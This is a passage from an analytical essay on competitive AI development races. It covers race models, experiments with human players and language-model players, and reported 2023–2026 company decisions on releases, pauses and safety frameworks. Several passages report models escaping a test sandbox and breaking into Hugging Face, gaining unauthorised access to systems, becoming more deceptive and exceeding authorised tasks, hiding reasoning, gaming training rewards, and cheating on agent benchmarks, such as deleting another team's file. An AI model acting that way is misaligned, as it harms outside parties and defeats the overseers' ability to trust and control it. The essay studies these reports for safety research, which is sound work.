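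The two numbers describe different events, and neither is a measurement. The catastrophes the panel considered might not end the companies' profits, and Gan's figure applies only to an especially dangerous period. But the numbers differ by a factor of about 25, so the choice between them matters more than most refinements to the models. The speed of safety progress is also hard to measure, because researchers would need to put safety and capability on the same scale to say how far one lags behind the other.

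The commercial assumptions are easier to check. Economists could estimate *a* and *b* from how a company's revenue changes after it or a rival releases a better model, though they would have to separate this effect from growth in the whole market. Market shares and profits can show how much a company loses by coming second. These figures are less informative about a future race to AGI, in which the winner might take a much larger share of the gains.

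Companies already know the delay between building a system and revealing it, and outsiders could measure it if companies published the dates. Companies or governments could also reduce this delay fairly quickly, unlike the hazard. In the example with a hazard of 0.11, cutting the delay from six months to three would make pacing possible.

No company's accounts can show whether rivals would slow down if one developer did. The suicide region depends on the assumption that they wouldn't, while the equilibria with pacing require each developer to expect that the others would. A developer could test this by visibly slowing down for a limited time and watching whether its rivals follow, but it would lose ground if they didn't.

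## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Researchers can study how rivals respond to caution without asking a real company to slow down. They have paid volunteers to play competing developers, had language models play the same game, and run longer exercises in which people act as government and company leaders.

### Which behaviour spreads

The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers imitate successful developers instead of calculating their best move. Two developers compete over many rounds. Safe development costs 1 a round and moves a developer one step forward. Unsafe development costs nothing and is faster, at 1.5 steps a round in the paper's main example. Each round, the developers split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

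A developer that cuts corners may suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which it worked unsafely. It may also get caught and earn nothing that round. In a simulated population, some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to strategies that earn more.

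The length of the race largely decides which strategy that is. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings from each round. Two unsafe developers reach it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but each has to avoid a setback to keep its share. Both would do better by being safe if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is less than 1, which is true when the risk is above 33 percent. Yet unsafe development still spreads at risks of up to 78 percent, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between those two figures, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves all the developers worse off.

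In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and safe development spreads more easily. If the risk is low, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take more risks. But they measure welfare by the developers' earnings, so the recommendation doesn't account for harm to the public.

Adding developers to a short race widens the range of risks in which they end up worse off, because a single reckless team can take the prize. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, also found that unsafe development spreads less when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Both results come from simulations, and real developers may not imitate one another as the simulated ones do.

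### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into an online experiment, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and position. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, giving it an expected length of nine rounds.

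The table shows what a player earned in each round.

| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers follow from the model. An unsafe player facing a safe one takes 60 percent of a market worth 4, or 2.4. The safe player gets the other 1.6 and pays 1 for safety.

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each pair played with a maximum risk of a setback of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds, however often they had played unsafe.

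Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race happens to end after five rounds. Player A plays unsafe in the first round and safe from then on. The outcome depends on how Player B responds.

| B's choices | Final positions (A, B) | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 5.5, 5 | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe in round 2 only | 5.5, 5.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Unsafe in rounds 2 and 3 | 5.5, 6 | 5.6 | 81.6 |

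If B stays safe, A can win the race by half a step with a single unsafe choice, at only a 12 percent risk of a setback. One unsafe choice lets B tie and two let B win, though the second raises B's risk to 24 percent. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so a player who is slightly behind has a very strong reason to catch up.

### Two predictions that failed

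Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or had no partner. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 choices.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the share of unsafe choices was 56 percent in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no such link.

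Surprisingly, people didn't respond to the higher risk, even though it changed the incentives so much. When each player must be either safe or unsafe throughout and the maximum risk is 60 percent, Domingos and Han's formulas give each player an average of 59 if both are safe and 27 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player averages 49 and the safe rival averages 5. This is an assurance game, in which safe play is the better choice for anyone who thinks the rival is more than about 68 percent likely to be safe.

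At 90 percent, a lone unsafe player gets only 12 and two unsafe players get 7 each, so the same threshold falls to about 3 percent. Participants still played unsafe just as often. They may not have worked out the odds, or may have wanted to win for its own sake. The real game was more complicated because players could mix the two choices, and one unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was always safe.

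Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model, which does include strategies that respond to the rival, also predicted a large drop in unsafe play as risk rose. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, at the main settings, the model predicts 98 percent unsafe play at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. The model comes close to the human results only when its players respond weakly to earnings and often try strategies at random.

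The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing their first results. Its members played unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison of averages. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality, risk attitude and partners' influence on each other. The groups also played at different times and differed in make-up, with South Africans forming 69 percent of the group with a 10 percent maximum risk but only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum.

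### Copying a rival and falling behind

After rejecting both of their registered hypotheses, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. Because they chose these analyses afterwards, the findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

The table gives the coefficients from the fullest version of a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an unsafe choice change with the circumstances.

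| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of playing unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 times as high |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 26 percent lower |
| The player's first choice in the race was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 times as high, but this could be chance |
| The player's own last choice was unsafe | −0.193 | No clear difference |

The figure for copying applies to players who had just played safe and were about level in the race. Such a player with a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 65 percent chance after the rival played unsafe. Copying appeared in every version of this regression that included the rival's last move.

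The effect was weaker in the model Domingos and Han preregistered, with a coefficient of 0.282 that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model gives each pair its own tendency to play unsafe. Because the researchers matched strangers, a pair's shared tendency may itself come from copying, so the model could understate the effect.

The evidence that falling behind makes people play unsafe is much weaker, even though the paper's title is about this effect. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players' last choices were safe. In that case, falling from level to one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe play to about 57 percent. The effect is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. In the regression, players who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. One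 difficulty is that unsafe choices put people ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

### Language models in the same race

A larger team that included Domingos and Han then had language models play the game, and published the results in August 2026. The team first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, could follow the race, since a model can return a valid move without tracking who is ahead. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the correct payoffs for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

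Qwen's choices also depended on irrelevant labels. The team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and presented the game with different background stories. Six of the stories changed Qwen's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the rules were the same. Only Qwen, a small model, took the full comprehension test, so it is unclear how well the other models understood the game.

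The team compared seven other models with the human participants over the first five rounds. People played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. Some models responded to risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe at the lowest maximum risk but only 54 percent of the time at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every level of maximum risk.

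Similar averages can also hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but the rival's last move predicted its choices much less well than it predicted people's. Changing the description of a model's executive from the most risk-averse to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Using such simulations to forecast what companies will do is therefore risky, because a sentence in the instructions can determine the result.

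Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, so neither model showed a steady effect of group size. This is not a good test of Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors make the problem worse, because the team ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, had no matching two-player races, and used payoffs that changed with the number of players.

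### Governments and companies around a table

Role-play exercises can include spying, diplomacy and broken promises, which a game with two options leaves out. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with between three and 70 participants, who played presidents, defence ministers, heads of AI labs and many other roles. A facilitator decided the consequences of their actions.

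These events developed into a game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take two policy actions per turn and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator rolls dice to settle uncertain outcomes, including whether the most powerful AI turns out to be safe.

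*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies in these games usually raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until late in the game. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most powerful AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did.

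In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Games tended to end better when governments coordinated or when players paused development before reaching the most powerful systems.

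Most of these players knew something about the subject. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their behaviour suggests that knowing the dangers of a race isn't enough to make people stop, at least when they are playing a role and nothing real is at stake.

The rules probably account for some of the racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and they gave the teams conditions for winning. The same three people designed, ran and reported on the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules are less likely to explain the refusals to wait, since the facilitator openly offered that choice. But a team near the end of a game may have had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting.

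### How a test of competition would differ

In Domingos and Han's experiment, only the player who took the risk could suffer from it. Racing is more tempting when the hazard is shared, as in Gan's model, so the experiment may understate the problem. But people may also hold back when their choices could hurt someone else, which Domingos and Han didn't test.

Participants also had only two minutes for each choice and played for £2. Executives have months, legal advice and a reputation to protect, which could make them more careful. But they also stand to gain billions and may have spent years trying to beat a particular rival.

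A more basic problem is that every participant had a rival. Domingos and Han varied the risk and kept the competition the same, so their experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The role-play exercises had no group without rivals either. Some of the psychological studies described earlier did include a group that didn't compete, but none of those studies involved a race where unsafe work was faster.

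An experiment could fill this gap by having some people play alone, with the 100 units guaranteed unless they suffer a setback. If they earned 1 unit for each safe round and 2 for each unsafe one, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round game would leave them about 6 units worse off on average. Anyone who understood the rules and wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore always play safe. If solo players still chose the unsafe option about half the time, confusion or carelessness could explain most of the 56 percent that Domingos and Han observed. If they almost never chose it, the rivalry would be the likely cause.

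## What AI companies did under competitive pressure

Since late 2022, journalists and employees have described several occasions when an AI company hurried because of a rival. Their accounts make it likely that rivalry has led companies to bring some releases forward and shorten some safety tests. The evidence in these accounts that hurrying caused serious harm is much weaker. In 2026, the same companies also delayed or withheld some of their strongest models.

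### Hurried releases from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its public launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of AI governance had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Google described the launch as a limited experiment and said that responsible AI remained a priority. The clearest damage was to Google itself, whose parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in an advertisement.

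OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that one employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

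Families of ChatGPT users who died by suicide later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed the release of GPT-4o to beat Google. In the first of these cases, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The tests that OpenAI reportedly shortened were for dangers such as help with weapons, so more time on them might not have revealed how the model would respond to a user in distress.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to pressure to keep ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

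Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, a few weeks before publishing a safety report for it, and called the release experimental. OpenAI, which said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, released it in April without a report. Musk's company, then called xAI, released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests before the public starts using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late or short.

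In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and other products and released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. A senior executive said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. This is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence about safety, since the employees reportedly wanted the extra time to make a better product.

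Most of these accounts involve OpenAI, but that could be because more of its employees talk to journalists. Only the GPT-4o and Financial Times reports are directly about how long testing took, and both depend mainly on anonymous sources.

### Customers, investors and a security breach

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to show growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* covers two weeks in which each company warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released its most powerful model so far, and filed confidentially for a share sale.

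At the start of September, Anthropic loosened some safeguards after customers complained that its models refused too many legitimate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its new models would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and that cybersecurity interventions would fall by roughly 60 percent per session for some users.

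In this case, commercial pressure changed a safeguard but may not have weakened it. Suppose a filter blocks 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. It could intervene 85 percent less often and still stop all 10 harmful requests if it blocked only six or seven of the harmless ones. To know whether safety fell, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests now get through.

The most serious incident of the year happened during testing rather than after a release. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as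 much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI's safety margin was therefore smaller than it later thought necessary, and an outside organisation was harmed as a result. Rivalry might explain why OpenAI had not already introduced wider monitoring, since the computing power could go to research instead. But OpenAI might also have misjudged which runs were dangerous, and a company with no rivals could make the same mistake. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

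### Models the companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of users because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the restriction was less of a sacrifice than it seemed. Some people also suspect that calling a model too dangerous is a way to advertise it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* notes that OpenAI made a similar claim about GPT-2 in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there.

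On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

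OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The slowdown was short, but OpenAI says it came at "great cost". In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) says the extra monitoring used a substantial amount of computing power and suspects that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded.

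OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's written safety policy had committed it to pausing at the "critical" level. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious, despite the pressure to move quickly to win customers.

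OpenAI's slowdown was a poor test of whether rivals would follow, because the company disclosed its two-week pause only after it ended. A week after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it released updated models at the start of September. Anthropic may have put keeping up ahead of safety, or its safeguards may really have been better.

On 28 September, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. The decision is hard to reconcile with the view that competition forces companies to release whatever they have, but it was easier for OpenAI than it would have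 been for a company with a single product. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models the week before and was about to release more. By mid-November, OpenAI had also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Governments caused some of the other delays. In June the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a government directive made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions could make America lose the race. These cases show that a government can delay a release despite competition, but they aren't evidence of how companies behave when governments don't intervene.

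Withholding a model from the public may not slow development. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data. A company that does this protects the public from misuse of the model but still uses it to build the next one. The Hugging Face breach also showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

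### What employees say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training new models there and at OpenAI. In his resignation post, quoted in Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped them, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

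This closely resembles the "saviour premium" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where each developer hurries because it thinks it is the safer one. Coxon's account carries some weight because he had worked at both companies and chose to leave the industry. But it is about motives and doesn't identify a test that either company skipped or shortened.

Some people who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) reports that he also wrote that he considered the risk from current models low. His worry was about systems that improve themselves, so his warning doesn't imply that Anthropic tested its current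 products too little.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) presents his statement and Coxon's as signs that people in the industry think they can't safely slow the race on their own. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

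OpenAI also lost several senior people by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. These departures are weak evidence unless the people who left explain why, because staff leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, such as a share sale.

In November, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources said the models increasingly concealed their reasoning and had learned to game the rewards used in training. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

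Both companies replied that they were willing to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even at a commercial cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

Critics reply that such warnings make the products sound powerful and invite regulation that would protect the biggest companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. That is a good reason to discount official statements, but a weaker reason to discount employees who speak anonymously or resign. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also mentions that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about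 catastrophe, which they probably wouldn't have wanted if they thought the warnings were good for business.

The employees are therefore probably sincere, and they have seen models that outsiders haven't. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) cites this as a reason to listen to them, but concedes that outsiders can't validate such vague warnings. The people who speak to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. Their testimony is good evidence that many insiders feel trapped in a race, but it can't establish how much the race has reduced testing.

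### Different cheating rates in one market

Companies selling similar products to the same customers produce models that differ in how well they behave, so competition alone does not determine how careful developers are. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often 20 models cheat when working as agents, either by fooling the scoring system or by crossing a boundary instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

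The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
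| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The rates for Google's three models alone range from 8 to 63 percent, so the differences can't all come from how much competition a company faces. Developers can evidently make their models much more honest while still competing. OpenAI had the lowest rate while selling some of the most capable models.

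CheatBench, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in October, shows a similar pattern with higher cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating probability of 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, so the rates depend heavily on the test. The ranking of developers also depends on what the test measures. Two Gemini 4 models did very well when Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, with only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of attacks succeeding.

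These results don't show that competition is harmless. Every company in the table has rivals, and all of them might have done better without any. Even a 0.8 percent rate matters for a system that people use all day. An agent given 100 similar opportunities to cheat, each carrying that risk independently, would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

Customers also notice and dislike it when a model cheats. Reducing cheating makes the product more reliable, so the market rewards this kind of safety work. The market rewards preventing shared hazards much less, so a developer could have a very low cheating rate and still spend too little on preventing those hazards.

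### Expert opinion and the missing comparison

In a study by Saeri and colleagues, a panel of 272 experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent without new precautions and above 10 percent with the mitigations.

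The experts evidently didn't think the dangers of racing were unavoidable. But they answered in late 2025, before the breaches and pauses of 2026, and they counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Their figures therefore can't be used as estimates of how likely the far worse disasters that Coxon and Hubinger fear are.

Their judgement also can't show how much testing companies would have done without rivals. A monopolist might test for longer, but it might also become complacent or hurry to please its investors.

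Better tools make the companies' testing times harder to interpret. An automated system may run in a day the tests that took a team of people a month in 2023, so OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times could be correct. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A week of testing may therefore cover more questions than it used to but give less assurance about how a model will behave in use.

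Researchers could more easily check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch if companies published four dates for every model: when the final version was ready, when testers received it, when they finished, and when the company released it. Surprise launches would be the most informative, because other companies could not have planned their testing around them.

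## Whether competition can raise safety standards

Competition can also raise safety standards if customers, staff or investors prefer careful developers and rivals have to become more careful to win them over. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and it is Anthropic's main justification for building some of the most capable systems while warning about them. This kind of competition probably helped written safety commitments spread after 2023, but companies later weakened some of the commitments that could have been most burdensome. Evidence from hospitals, vehicle inspection, banking and aircraft manufacturing helps explain why competition protects people in some markets and endangers them in others.

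### How a race to the top would work

As Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a careful company can make its rivals safer too. Others can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract talented people its rivals want to hire, which gives the rivals a reason to copy those practices.

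Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from recruitment. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of a responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that matters little to them, which would mislead the rival. A rival can also take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

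Amodei says he doesn't mean that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. The harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first if even the best safety practices are far from adequate, as thezvi believes.

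Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in front. If Anthropic could keep most of its influence from second place, it could slow down a little without weakening its strategy much. Nobody has measured how much influence it would lose, or how much its lead has sped up its rivals.

In October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Constantin reports in *I take responsibility* (2026) that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

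These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But a race to the top also requires that safety measures win business, because otherwise rivals have no commercial reason to copy them. Amodei's own list includes a counterexample, since Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

### How written safety frameworks spread

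Safety frameworks are a good test of the strategy, because Anthropic published the first one partly in the hope that others would follow. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

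OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework, to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. By the spring of 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

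Anthropic (2026) counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as successes of its policy. But as Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics*, similar frameworks don't prove that one caused the other, because pressure from regulators could have produced both. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and governments convened the companies in Seoul. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also been promoting such policies. Anthropic probably made it easier for other developers to write a framework by showing what one could look like, but it is hard to say how many would have written one anyway.

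The frameworks had some practical effects. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. It says some other companies have since introduced similar filters. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws may be the most lasting result, since companies can abandon voluntary practices whenever they like.

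Even so, not all rivals have risen to Anthropic's level. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine developers. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all received failing grades, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, but xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In a statement to Axios, Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

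The index also describes companies loosening their restrictions, and they may have copied one another in doing so. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Competition for defence contracts may explain this, but so may a change in what governments wanted. The spread of the frameworks is hard to explain for the same reason.

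### Commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, which had allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The new version allowed it to release more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the overall danger would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

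The reasoning in the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has some merit. If anyone can already use a rival's system to plan an attack, a second system with the same ability may add little danger. But two systems rarely have the same weaknesses, so a second one gives an attacker another chance. OpenAI also judges the added danger itself, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

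If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. Suppose most companies have safeguards of strength 10, and one releases a dangerous system with safeguards of strength 4. The others could each drop to 5 and still be more protective than that rival. If the rival then dropped to 2, they could drop to 3. The requirement not to raise the overall danger should prevent this, but only if companies apply it strictly even when that is against their own interests.

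Other developers had added similar exceptions before OpenAI did. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

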